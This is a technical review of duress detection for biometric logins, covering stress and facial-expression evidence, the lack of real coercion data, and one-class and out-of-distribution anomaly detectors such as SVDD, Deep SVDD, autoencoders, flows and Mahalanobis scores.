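*Cyber Coercion Detection Using LLM-Assisted Multimodal Biometric System* (Almehmadi, 2025) combines biometric signals with information about what the user is doing. Its example is an administrator who deletes a database because someone has threatened him. The proposed system measures typing, mouse movements and heart rate, and a one-class detector trained on normal behaviour scores how unusual they are. A large language model processes the user's commands and emails alongside the company's policies and produces a second score. The system reports coercion only if signs of stress occur together with a sign from the context, such as a threatening message or a command outside the user's role.

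This is a sensible design, because a threatening email can show the cause of stress, which a heart rate can't. But the test involved no coerced people. Almehmadi recorded one sequence of office tasks and made 20 versions by slightly varying the timing and mouse movements. To represent coercion, he replaced parts of these with typing, mouse movements and heart signals recorded under stress, taken from two public datasets, SWELL-KW and WESAD. In half the scenarios he also added an email that read "we will harm you if you do not delete the whole database".

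The system reached an AUROC of 1.00 with all the signals combined, compared with 0.93 to 0.96 for single signals. The stressed segments came from different people than the normal ones, and other researchers had recorded them in other laboratories, so a detector could have reached the perfect score without recognising stress. Almehmadi calls the performance an upper bound and says the results do not show that the system can tell coercion from ordinary work stress.

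One of the errors suggests a risk of adding context. When the simulated user deleted the database with no email and no inserted stress, the language model still reported mild signs of stress in all 20 versions and suggested coercion with an average confidence of 72 percent. The unusual command seems to have influenced how the model interpreted the body signals. Combining context with body signals strengthens the evidence only if the context doesn't bias how the signals are interpreted.

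A system at Alice's door has less context than one on an office computer. It has no email to examine, and Alice opens the door every morning, so the act itself isn't unusual. Useful context would have to come from the camera's wider view or from the time and place.

Meanwhile, developers of authentication systems are trying to make them less sensitive to stress. Halim, Chekole and Zhou (2026), in *LABBA*, identify users by the sound of their breath as they blow on a phone. They list stress, fatigue and emotion among the causes of varying behaviour that lead systems to reject legitimate users. Their system uses a language model to allow for this variation, and was 99.46 percent accurate with 50 participants, against 99.09 percent for a fixed threshold. They consider six kinds of attack, including imitation and replayed recordings, but not coercion. If the system does tolerate stress, it will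 also be more likely to accept a user who is breathing hard because of a threat.

### Whether fear has a face

The experiments so far have measured sweat, heartbeats, brain waves and typing. A door camera mainly records a face, and detecting duress from facial micro-movements relies on frightened people making a recognisable fear expression. Psychologists disagree about how often that happens.

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed whether people reliably make the expected face when they feel an emotion, whether they make it only then, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than expected by chance, but that expressions of the same emotion vary a great deal, even among people in the same situation. Similar facial movements can also express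 different emotions. They concluded that no one can confidently infer a person's emotion from facial movements alone.

In the meta-analysis *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols pooled studies that had induced an emotion and recorded the face. An emotion and its full predicted expression occurred together at an average rate of 0.13, or 0.23 when partial expressions were included. The correlation between how strongly people reported feeling an emotion and how strongly their faces showed it was 0.30. These averages cover six emotions, only one of which is fear.

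Other researchers defend the link. In a 2023 comment on the meta-analysis, Zachary Witkower, Nicholas Rule and Jessica Tracy argued that its results support the link because the associations are clearly greater than zero and of a respectable size for psychology. In *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide*, Alan Cowen and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to analyse about six million videos from 144 countries. They found that particular expressions tend to accompany particular situations, such as weddings or fireworks, in similar ways around the world. However, they did not measure what the people in the videos felt.

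The two sides mean different things by "reliable". A modest association can be real, and theoretically important, while being of little use for judging one person at one moment. A rough calculation shows how little. Suppose an expression score correlated at 0.30 with whether a login was coerced, in a test with equal numbers of coerced and normal logins. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of the same width, the curves would be

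$$d = \frac{2 \times 0.30}{\sqrt{1-0.30^2}} \approx 0.63$$

standard deviations apart. That corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the detector would catch about 15 percent of the coerced logins.

Real duress might be easier to detect than laboratory stress because a knife is more frightening than anything in a laboratory. It might also be harder to detect, because the man behind Alice wants the login to look normal and may be watching her in the screen, which gives her a strong reason to control her face.

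The dispute matters most for methods that look for a standard fear expression. A detector that compares Alice only with her own past logins largely avoids it, but may give her as high an anomaly score the first time she laughs during a login as when she is afraid. Software that labels expressions, including vision-language models, can identify the feeling behind an expression only if the link between faces and feelings is strong enough.

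### Looking for fear at airports

From 2007, after earlier trials, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, deployed specially trained officers across the country to watch passengers for behaviour that it associated with stress, fear and deception. Officers gave points for each sign and picked out passengers with high totals for further screening. They were looking for people who might be planning harm, not for victims of coercion, but like a machine learning system for detecting duress, they had to infer a hidden cause from visible nervousness.

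The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2010 that the TSA had expanded the programme nationally before establishing that it had a sound scientific basis. From 2004 to 2008, about two billion passengers boarded at airports using the programme. Officers referred about 152,000 of them for extra screening, and the police arrested 1,083, or 0.7 percent of those referred. Many of the arrests were for immigration offences, outstanding warrants or false documents.

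Reviews of more than 400 studies found that people detect deception from behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better, according to the GAO's *TSA Should Limit Future Funding for Behavior Detection Activities* (2013). The TSA had by then spent about $900 million on its behaviour detection programme. It later revised its list of signs, and in 2017 the GAO concluded that the agency had no valid evidence for 28 of the remaining 36.

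This history is not direct evidence against a duress detector, because hiding a plan is different from being threatened, and the TSA's officers had no record of how each passenger normally looked, whereas a door system could have a good record of how Alice normally looks. It does show that a programme can run for a long time without anyone being able to tell whether it works. A traveller who is nervous about flying may look the same to an officer as one who is nervous about carrying a bomb, and travellers with bombs are so rare that officers get almost no feedback on their judgements.

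### The seconds at the sensor

Most of these methods need more time than a door login allows.

| Signal | Source | Length of recording |
|---|---|---|
| Body signals of poker players | Research cited by Matthew and Anderson | About 15 minutes |
| Heart rate and brain waves during music | Wolotsky and colleagues | 1 minute |
| Typing, mouse and heart rate | Almehmadi | 1 minute at a time |
| Skin conductance | Gupta and Gao | About 10 seconds |

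Skin conductance comes closest, and Gupta and Gao chose it partly because it responds faster than heart rate. That speed may matter less here, because the man threatens Alice before she reaches the door, so she arrives frightened and the sensor only has to measure a level that is already high. Knowing what level to expect is harder. The experiments compared each person with a calm baseline from the same sitting, but a system at the door would have to use readings from earlier days, when the weather, her health and her hand cream may have been different. Gupta and Gao did not test whether readings are repeatable from day to day.

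Some researchers measure movement instead of emotion. In *Liveness is not enough*, Wu, He and colleagues (2020) study what they call puppet attacks, in which an attacker places an unwilling victim's finger on a fingerprint sensor. They add a behaviour check to the fingerprint match. They report an average balanced accuracy of 96.04 percent with 5 training examples and 99.28 percent with 100. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to accepting the right attempts and rejecting the wrong ones. The check need not detect fear, since a finger moved by someone else may simply move differently. The result therefore does not carry over to Alice if she puts her own finger on the sensor because of the knife.

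*A Behavioral-Based Fingerprint Liveness and Willingness Detection System* (Almehmadi, 2022) addresses the case of a user who places her own finger unwillingly. A phone camera under a sheet of glass films the fingertip for six seconds at 960 images per second. Software then measures how the print forms, including the order in which its features appear, the angle of the finger and small movements after the finger has settled. The experiment included 17 unwilling placements for each combination of wet or dry skin and wet or dry glass, compared with 24 willing ones. Almehmadi later wrote that the approach had high potential for separating the two. A volunteer told to be unwilling may behave differently from an employee desperate to look willing, so the method would need a test in which people try to hide their reluctance.

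### The missing recordings

To measure a detection rate, researchers need examples known to be genuine, called ground truth. For duress, they would need recordings of people really being forced to log in, preferably with recordings of the same people on normal days. None of the experiments here had such recordings. They used a horror film, a false accusation, an actor, simulated users, or stress data from unrelated studies.

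Researchers can easily collect pictures of acted fear by asking volunteers to look frightened, but the labels then record only what the volunteers were asked to show, not whether they felt afraid. If the volunteers all widen their eyes because they think fear looks that way, a network trained on the pictures will learn to detect widened eyes. It can then score very well on other acted pictures and still miss a real victim whose face barely moves.

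Ethics committees won't let researchers threaten people convincingly. Wolotsky and colleagues chose not to even simulate coercion through extreme stress, citing the risk of lasting psychological harm. Almehmadi calls genuine coercion experiments nearly impossible and says researchers can only avoid the problem or simulate coercion as well as possible.

Real incidents could supply recordings, but there are few of them. Gupta and Gao cite FBI figures of 1,094 robberies of US commercial banks in the third quarter of 2009, of which 58 involved a vault or safe. That rate would give about 230 vault or safe cases a year nationwide. Only some would involve an employee under threat at a biometric sensor, and the banks would have to share the footage. Unreported incidents would remain in the records as normal logins, so a detector trained on those records would learn to treat them as normal.

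A small collection would also leave the detection rate very uncertain. If a detector caught 27 of 30 coerced people, its measured detection rate would be 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 73 to 98 percent. Recording each person many times would not narrow the interval much, because recordings of the same person tend to resemble each other.

The problem was still open in late 2025, when Almehmadi named the lack of data on genuine coercion as a limitation and proposed a larger study of at least 150 people from several organisations, which would record both everyday work stress and role-played coercion. Role-play cannot show how people behave under a real threat, but it could test the premise with the least evidence. A study could record the same employees on several days when they are calm, out of breath, late, upset about something else, and under pressure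 from an actor who has told them to look normal. A detector that could not tell when the actor was coercing them would be unlikely to work at a real entrance.

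## Learning what is normal for one class

A company with no recordings of employees under duress can still have thousands of recordings of ordinary logins. One-class learning trains a detector on normal examples only, and the detector scores a new input by how poorly it fits them. Nobody has to know in advance what coercion looks like. But normal examples alone don't show which departures from normal matter, so the method works only if the anomalies sought fall outside the region that normal examples occupy.

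### Drawing a boundary

The one-class support vector machine, which Schölkopf and colleagues (2001) introduced in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, looks for a flat boundary with most of the normal examples on one side and the origin, the point where every feature is zero, on the other. For $n$ training examples with features $\varphi(x_i)$, it solves

$$\min_{w,\rho,\xi}\ \frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2-\rho+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle w,\varphi(x_i)\rangle\ge\rho-\xi_i,\ \ \xi_i\ge 0$$

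Here $w$ sets the direction of the boundary, $\rho$ is a threshold, and $\xi_i$ measures how far example $i$ falls short of that threshold. The boundary lies at a distance of $\rho/\|w\|$ from the origin. The first two terms push the boundary away from the origin, towards the data, and the last term adds a penalty for every example on the origin's side of the boundary.

A flat cut would be too crude for most data, so the method usually measures similarity with a kernel such as $k(x,x')=e^{-\gamma\|x-x'\|^2}$. This is equivalent to mapping the inputs into a much larger space, where a flat cut corresponds to a curved boundary around the original data. To score a new picture of Alice, the detector adds up its weighted similarities to some of her training pictures, called support vectors, and compares the sum with $\rho$. A picture unlike any of them gets a sum near zero and is flagged as anomalous.

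The parameter $\nu$, between 0 and 1, is an upper bound on the share of training examples outside the boundary and a lower bound on the share that are support vectors, which lie on the boundary or outside it. With 100 training pictures of Alice and $\nu=0.05$, at most five fall outside. The upper bound does not apply to new pictures, and it does not guarantee any detection rate.

Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, enclose the data in a ball instead. Their method, SVDD for short, finds the smallest ball that contains most of the examples:

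$$\min_{R,c,\xi}\ R^2+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\varphi(x_i)-c\|^2\le R^2+\xi_i,\ \ \xi_i\ge 0$$

where $c$ is the centre, $R$ the radius, and $\nu$ has the same role as before. With the kernel above, the two methods produce the same detector. The kernel places every example at distance one from the origin, on the surface of a sphere. A ball that overlaps this surface covers a round cap of it, and a plane could slice off the same cap.

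Boundary methods remain attractive, according to *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* (2025), because they learn an explicit boundary without strong assumptions about how the data is distributed. But they depend heavily on the features people supply and on how varied the normal examples are.

### Six pictures of Alice

Suppose we describe each picture of Alice by two features, how wide her eyes are open and how bright the light on her face is, both on a made-up scale from 0 to 10. She enrols one morning, and the camera takes six pictures with the features (3, 4), (5, 4), (4, 3), (4, 5), (3.5, 4) and (4.5, 4). The smallest circle around them has its centre at (4, 4) and a radius of 1. SVDD without a kernel finds this circle if $\nu$ is below 1/6, because it is then not allowed to leave any picture outside.

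Consider two new pictures of Alice. In the first, at (7, 4), the lighting is as usual but her eyes are wide with fear. In the second, at (4, 7), she is calm and the winter sun is shining in her face. Both are at a distance of 3 from the centre, so both raise an alarm with the same score.

If the six normal pictures instead come from different months of a year, their features might be (3, 4), (5, 4), (4, 0), (4, 2), (4, 6) and (4, 8). The centre is still (4, 4), but the radius is now 4, so neither new picture raises an alarm, and the method avoids the false alarm but also misses the real anomaly. The circle had to grow to include the changes in the light. Because a circle is equally wide in every direction, it now also includes eyes opened much wider than Alice's were in any of the six pictures.

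An ellipse can be longer in one direction than in the other. To fit one, we divide each feature's squared difference from the mean by that feature's variance, then add the results to get a score. The full version of this score, the squared Mahalanobis distance, also accounts for correlations between features, which are zero here. Over the year, the variances are 0.33 for the eyes and 6.67 for the light. The frightened picture scores $3^2/0.33$, or 27, and the sunlit one $3^2/6.67$, or 1.35. The highest score among the six training pictures is 3, so if we set the limit at 3, only the frightened picture raises an alarm.

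| Normal pictures | Shape | Limit | Frightened picture | Sunlit picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One morning | Circle | 1 | 3, alarm | 3, alarm |
| One year | Circle | 4 | 3, no alarm | 3, no alarm |
| One morning | Ellipse | 3 | 21.6, alarm | 27, alarm |
| One year | Ellipse | 3 | 27, alarm | 1.35, no alarm |

An ellipse fitted to the pictures from one morning doesn't help. It even rates the sunlit picture as the more anomalous, because the light barely changed while the camera was taking them. Fitting the circle to more varied data doesn't help either. The example also makes detection easier, because Alice's eyes hardly vary all year. If something had startled her on one of the six days, the ellipse would have been wider along the eye measurement, the direction that matters for detecting duress.

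*Application of a Ten-Variate Prediction Ellipsoid for Normalized Data*, by Prykhodko and Trukhov (2024), applies this kind of boundary to real faces. The features are ten distances between points on the face, such as the width of the mouth, each divided by the distance between the eyes. The researchers fitted each detector to 100 photographs of one person, then tested it on 100 more of the same person and 200 of another person.

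| Detector | Flagged, other person (of 200) | Flagged, same person (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid, after transforming the features towards bell curves | 195 | 3 |
| Ellipsoid, original features | 191 | 8 |
| Autoencoder | 192 | 13 |
| Isolation forest, which scores how few random splits isolate a point | 186 | 12 |
| One-class support vector machine | 182 | 23 |

Each detector had its own threshold setting, so these results don't cleanly rank the detectors. The support vector machine used $\nu=0.15$, which allows at most 15 of the 100 training photographs to fall outside the learned boundary, and 23 of the 100 new photographs fell outside it. The anomalies were photographs of a different person, so the experiment measured identity verification. A stretched mouth would change at least one of the ten distances, but Prykhodko and Trukhov did not test unusual expressions.

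A company could collect a year of pictures by keeping the picture from every login, but these might include a coerced login that nobody reported. A suitable $\nu$ gives some protection. With 250 logins, $\nu=0.004$ lets the boundary leave one picture outside, though not necessarily the coerced one.

### Training the features as well

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, train a network to produce features suited to the task. Their method, Deep SVDD, pulls the normal examples towards a fixed centre $c$ by minimising

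$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\varphi(x_i;W)-c\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\|W^{\ell}\|_F^2$$

where $W$ stands for all the network's weights and $W^{\ell}$ for those of layer $\ell$. The second term discourages large weights. The anomaly score of a new picture is its squared distance from the centre, $\|\varphi(x;W)-c\|^2$. To bring Alice's pictures close together, the network has to rely on what they have in common.

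It can also cheat. A network that sends every input to $c$ reduces the distance term to zero, and it then gives the same score of zero to Alice calm, Alice terrified and a potted plant. Ruff and colleagues call this trivial solution hypersphere collapse, and they choose the design of the network to prevent it:

- **The centre stays fixed.** If training could move $c$, the network could set all its weights to zero, which makes its output constant, and move the centre there. Ruff and colleagues instead set $c$ to the mean output of the network before this training begins, making sure that it differs from the output of an all-zero network.
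- **The layers have no bias terms.** A bias is a constant that a layer adds whatever the input. With biases, a network could ignore the picture and build $c$ out of constants.
- **The activation functions are unbounded.** A sigmoid unit levels off at 1, so large weights can hold it near 1 for every input, and it then works like a bias. The common ReLU unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, has no such ceiling.

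These restrictions also limit what the network can learn, as Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*. Several later methods change the objective instead, for example by adding artificial anomalies close to the normal data, penalising outputs that vary too little, or requiring the network to also reconstruct its input.

Abu Zaid and colleagues use a reversible network that stretches or shrinks volume by the same factor everywhere. They prove that fitting it to the data by maximum likelihood means minimising

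$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\varphi(x_i)-c\|^2-\ln|\det J|$$

where $|\det J|$ is the volume factor. The first term is the same as in Deep SVDD, and the second rules out collapse. In one dimension, take data with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, a network $\varphi(x)=ax$ with $a>0$, and a centre at 0. The loss is $a^2\sigma^2-\ln a$. Without the logarithm, the best choice would be $a=0$, which is collapse. With it, the loss becomes infinite as $a$ approaches zero, and the minimum is at $a=1/(\sigma\sqrt{2})$.

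Preventing collapse does not make the features useful. When Ruff and colleagues trained Deep SVDD on one class at a time from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and used the other nine as anomalies, the AUROC ranged from 0.51 for birds to 0.76 for ships. Researchers have since far surpassed those scores. Another experiment in the paper is closer to Alice's case. The network learned from 780 pictures of stop signs, then was tested on 270 ordinary ones and 20 that the researchers had altered to fool a classifier. The altered signs were still stop signs, so they were anomalous members of the class. The AUROC was 0.80. The highest-scoring pictures included some of the altered signs, but also ordinary signs that were badly cropped or seen from odd angles, the same problem as in the sunlit Alice example.

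### Reconstructing the input

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input through a narrow layer, the bottleneck, and then produces an approximate copy of the original from the result. Training on normal pictures minimises the reconstruction error, which is the mean squared difference between the original and the copy. Using this error as the anomaly score assumes that the network will reconstruct unfamiliar things badly.

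The size of the bottleneck is hard to choose. Ruff and colleagues explain that an autoencoder with no compression can copy its input, including any anomalies, while one with extreme compression can at best output the average picture. With extreme compression, the autoencoder would flag Alice's new glasses as an anomaly.

In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) show that a narrow bottleneck doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the normal examples lie on the diagonal between (1, 1) and (5, 5). An autoencoder can store the average of the two numbers and output it twice, which reconstructs every normal example perfectly. It also perfectly reconstructs (100, 100), which is far from the data, but turns the much closer point (4, 2) into (3, 3), an error of 1. Bouman and Heskes prove that for any fully trained linear autoencoder, anomalies with zero error exist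 at any distance from the data. Networks with ReLU units can behave the same way, because they often become linear beyond the edge of the data.

They also trained an autoencoder with a two-number bottleneck on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, then searched for images that it reconstructed well. One image resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed training image. A second autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, reconstructed a blend of the two very well. An autoencoder trained on the faces of all employees might reconstruct a morph of two of them equally well, though these experiments used only digits.

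Bouman and Heskes searched for these images deliberately, so their results don't show how often a natural anomaly would go undetected. An attacker who can run the autoencoder could search for such images too. Whether the failures occurred also depended on the random starting weights, and sometimes changed from one round of training to the next. A developer who has only normal pictures can't easily tell which training runs have the problem.

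A frightened face differs less from normal than a new digit does. It has the same skin, edges and shadows as a calm face, so an autoencoder that has learned to rebuild Alice's face in varied light and from varied angles may rebuild her frightened face almost as well.

### Density models and their likelihood failure

A density model estimates the density $p(x)$ of an input directly, and the detector flags inputs with a low value. A common type is the flow, a reversible network that turns an image into a vector with a simple bell-shaped distribution. It computes the density of the image from the density of the vector and how much the network stretches the space around the image. Researchers found that density models can fail in practice, and Le Lan and Dinh later proved that even a perfect density can be the wrong score.

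Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the likelihood, the density the model assigned, of new CIFAR-10 photographs and of photographed house numbers from a dataset called SVHN. In bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood, the new CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. For a typical pair of images, the model assigned the house number a density about $2^{3300}$ times that of the CIFAR-10 photograph.

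The same thing happened with two other types of density model, and averaging five copies of Glow made almost no difference. A Glow model trained on photographs of celebrities also assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to the faces. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images. Among the inputs tested on the CIFAR-10 model, images of a single colour had the highest likelihood.

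Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by the spread of the pixel values. The two collections have roughly the same average pixel values, but those of the house numbers vary less, so they "sit inside" the photographs. A one-dimensional model gives the idea. If the model is a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, data with the same mean and a variance of $v$ has an average log-likelihood of

$$-\frac{v}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant}$$

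which rises as $v$ shrinks. The prediction held when they reduced the contrast of images, moving every pixel towards mid-grey, and the likelihood went up. Their derivation covers flows that change volume by a constant factor and relies on an approximation, so it doesn't fully explain the other models.

A 2019 follow-up by the same group, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, builds on the fact that samples from a distribution in many dimensions lie far from its densest point. In a standard bell-shaped distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the origin, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away. A detector can therefore flag likelihoods far above the usual range as well as those far below it. Joan Serrà and colleagues (2020) found that simple images tend to get high likelihoods whatever they show, and proposed correcting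 the score according to how well an ordinary compression program shrinks the image.

Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson (2020) argued that flows fail mainly because they learn how neighbouring pixels relate to one another more than what the picture shows. This explanation seems the most useful one for a door camera. A colour crop of 112 × 112 pixels contains 37,632 numbers, and widening Alice's eyes changes a small share of them. The smoothness of the wall behind her could easily affect the likelihood more.

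### Pretrained features and current benchmarks

Most of the strongest recent detectors learn what is normal from image features instead of raw pixels. They get these features by passing each picture through a large network already trained on a huge general collection of images. According to Abu Zaid and colleagues, switching from pixels to such features markedly improved the performance of flows.

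The standard benchmarks, MVTec AD and VisA, contain photographs of manufactured objects. The training images show only flawless objects, while the test images include defective ones too. A cracked bottle is still a bottle, so these benchmarks are closer to Alice's case than those that train on cats and count dogs as anomalies. Jia Guo and colleagues (2025) report image-level AUROCs of 0.996 on MVTec AD and 0.987 on VisA for their detector Dinomaly, and 0.893 on a harder collection, Real-IAD. Dinomaly works like an autoencoder, but it learns to reconstruct the features output by a frozen pretrained network. Random noise in the bottleneck makes it harder for Dinomaly to reconstruct anomalies as accurately as normal images. Abu Zaid and colleagues replaced the flows in three existing flow-based detectors with ones that scale volume uniformly, and found consistent gains and more stable training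 on MVTec AD and VisA.

Scores that close to 1 leave little room to measure improvement, so Lars Heckler-Kram and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark, MVTec AD 2. Its objects vary a great deal even when flawless, its defects are very small, and its test pictures include changes in lighting. The leading methods they tried averaged below 60 percent on a measure of how well a detector outlines each defect. That figure isn't comparable with an AUROC, but the conditions that make the benchmark hard are also present at Alice's door. A narrow set of normal pictures is a fair sample of a bottle on a production line, which faces the same way under the same lamp all day, but an employee's face changes with her hair, her health and the season.

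Pretrained features also work well for identifying one person. In *Evaluating a Bimodal User Verification Robustness Against Synthetic Data Attacks* (2025), Gupta, Kumar and colleagues fitted a separate one-class detector to each of 86 people, using 512 features from a face recognition network. The detector compares how crowded the feature space is around a new picture with how crowded it is around that picture's nearest neighbours. It accepted 98.23 percent of genuine pictures and only 0.44 percent of other people's, though it also accepted 75.34 percent of synthetic faces made to resemble the user. Detecting fear in the user's own face would be harder than detecting a stranger, since face recognition networks learn to disregard expression.

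## What a classifier's features keep and discard

A company that already uses a trained face network at its door can calculate an anomaly score from the network's logits or feature vectors instead of training a separate detector. Researchers call such scores post-hoc because they need no retraining. They are moderately good at finding inputs from outside the known classes, but less promising for finding anomalous members of a class, because training rewards a classifier for ignoring differences between members.

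### Scores from the logits

The maximum softmax probability, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016, treats an input as unusual if the classifier's largest probability is low. As an anomaly score, it is

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=1-\max_c p_c$$

For the logits 5, 2 and 1 of the earlier example, this gives 1 − 0.936, or 0.064. The logits −3, −6 and −7 give the same score. The energy score, which Weitang Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards:

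$$s_{\text{energy}}(x)=-\log\sum_c e^{z_c}$$

It comes to −5.07 for the first set of logits and 2.93 for the second, so the second picture now counts as more unusual.

Fear can affect either score only by changing the logits. If Alice's logits stay at about 5, 2 and 1 when she is terrified, both scores stay the same. If her widened eyes make her look more like Bob, the maximum softmax probability will fall, but it will also fall when she looks more like him for any other reason.

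### Distances between feature vectors

Other scores use the feature vector. The Mahalanobis detector, from Kimin Lee and colleagues (2018), calculates the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and pools everyone's deviations from their own class mean into one covariance matrix:

$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\varphi(x_i)-\mu_{y_i})(\varphi(x_i)-\mu_{y_i})^{\top}$$

The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

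$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x)=\min_c\,(\varphi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\varphi(x)-\mu_c)$$

A door system that has already identified Alice could compare her only with her own mean. Because the classes share one covariance matrix, it would still measure the difference relative to how much employees in general vary. This is a compromise between a personal reference set and a company-wide one.

The nearest-neighbour score, from Yiyou Sun and colleagues (2022), makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It is the distance from the new feature vector to the $k$-th closest one in the training set:

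$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x)=\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x_{(k)})\|$$

### OpenMax and other early attempts

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, replaced the softmax with a layer called OpenMax, which can answer "unknown". They describe each picture by its list of class scores just before the softmax and average these lists over the correctly classified training pictures of each class. They then fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest distances between training pictures and their class average. This curve turns a new picture's distance into a probability $w_c$ that it is an outlier from class $c$. OpenMax reduces the scores of the top few classes accordingly and transfers what it removes to an extra class, numbered 0:

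$$\hat z_c=z_c(1-w_c),\qquad \hat z_0=\sum_c z_c w_c$$

Suppose a picture has logits of 5 for Alice and 2 and 1 for two other classes, and its outlier probability for Alice is 0.9. If OpenMax adjusts only the top class, Alice's score drops to 0.5 and the unknown class gets 4.5. A softmax over the four scores then gives the unknown class a probability of 0.88. The system rejects the input if the unknown class (class 0) wins or if the winning probability is too low (*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2021).

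OpenMax works well against images built to get a high score for one class, because the scores for related classes usually don't rise with it. A real hammerhead shark, by contrast, also scores fairly high as a great white. But Bendale and Boult concede that OpenMax's single average per class does not capture fine-grained differences, so OpenMax would miss a hammerhead altered to pass as a great white. They defend this average by arguing that a network which recognises objects from any viewpoint should produce nearly the same scores from every viewpoint. By the same reasoning, if the network recognises Alice whatever her expression, her scores should hardly change when she is afraid.

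Boult's group later changed the training instead of the last layer. According to Casola and Ali, he described two additions to the loss that use examples of unknown inputs. The entropic open-set loss pushes the probabilities for unknown inputs towards equality. ObjectoSphere also controls the length of the feature vector, by adding

$$\lambda\max(\xi-\|\varphi(x)\|,0)^2\ \text{ for known classes,}\qquad \lambda\|\varphi(x)\|^2\ \text{ for unknowns}$$

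where $\xi$ is a minimum length. Unknown inputs therefore end up near the origin and known ones far from it. In open-set face recognition, Boult's team trained a small ObjectoSphere network on top of existing face features, and it generally did better than a softmax tuned to the enrolled people. A frightened Alice is still a known person, so this training would push her feature vector outwards along with the rest.

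Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel's deep k-nearest neighbours (2018) checks every layer of the network. Papernot explained it at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019). At each layer, the system finds the training examples whose representations are closest to the new input's and looks up their labels. The anomaly score can be the number of labels that disagree with the classifier's answer:

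$$s(x)=\sum_{\ell}\left|\{i\in N_\ell(x): y_i\neq\hat y\}\right|$$

where $N_\ell(x)$ is the set of neighbours at layer $\ell$ and $\hat y$ is the predicted class. With 4 layers and 10 neighbours at each, the score runs from 0 to 40. An image altered to pass as Alice might have neighbours labelled "Bob" in the early layers and "Alice" in the last. When the real Alice is afraid, most of her neighbours should still be pictures of her, so the labels agree.

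### Present results

*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) compares post-hoc scores on classifiers trained on photographs from ImageNet (1,000 classes) and the smaller CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). The anomalies came from other image collections. Mahalanobis++ rescales every feature vector to length one before measuring distances, and the paper's own method, MahaVar, adds a term to Mahalanobis++.

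| Score | AUROC, ImageNet | Detection rate at 5% false alarms, ImageNet | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.81 | 34% | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Energy | 0.74 | 30% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.83 | 37% | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.80 | 37% | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.88 | 53% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| MahaVar | 0.89 | 55% | 0.91 | 0.84 |

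The ImageNet figures are averages over three networks, and some scores depend heavily on the network. ASH-S, a score that prunes small activations, was among the best on a ResNet-50 but had an AUROC of 0.23 on Swin-B, a transformer, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Detection also gets harder as the anomalies get closer to the known classes. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, MahaVar caught 84 percent of the images from iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, but only 24 percent of those from SSB-Hard, whose classes resemble ImageNet's. An image of a frightened Alice resembles a known class even more closely, because it belongs to the class of Alice's images.

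### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a classifier already labels every training example correctly. The cross-entropy loss is still above zero at that point, and further training lowers it by making each example look more decisively like its class. In three network designs and seven datasets, they found that the feature vectors of each class converge towards the class mean. They named this neural collapse. In a fully collapsed network, the within-class covariance goes to zero:

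$$\Sigma_W=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\varphi(x_i)-\mu_{y_i})(\varphi(x_i)-\mu_{y_i})^{\top}\to 0$$

The Mahalanobis score inverts this same matrix. Meanwhile, the class means spread out until they are equally far from their common centre and at equal angles to each other (120 degrees for three classes). The classifier's weights for each class line up with that class's mean, and the network in effect picks the class with the nearest mean.

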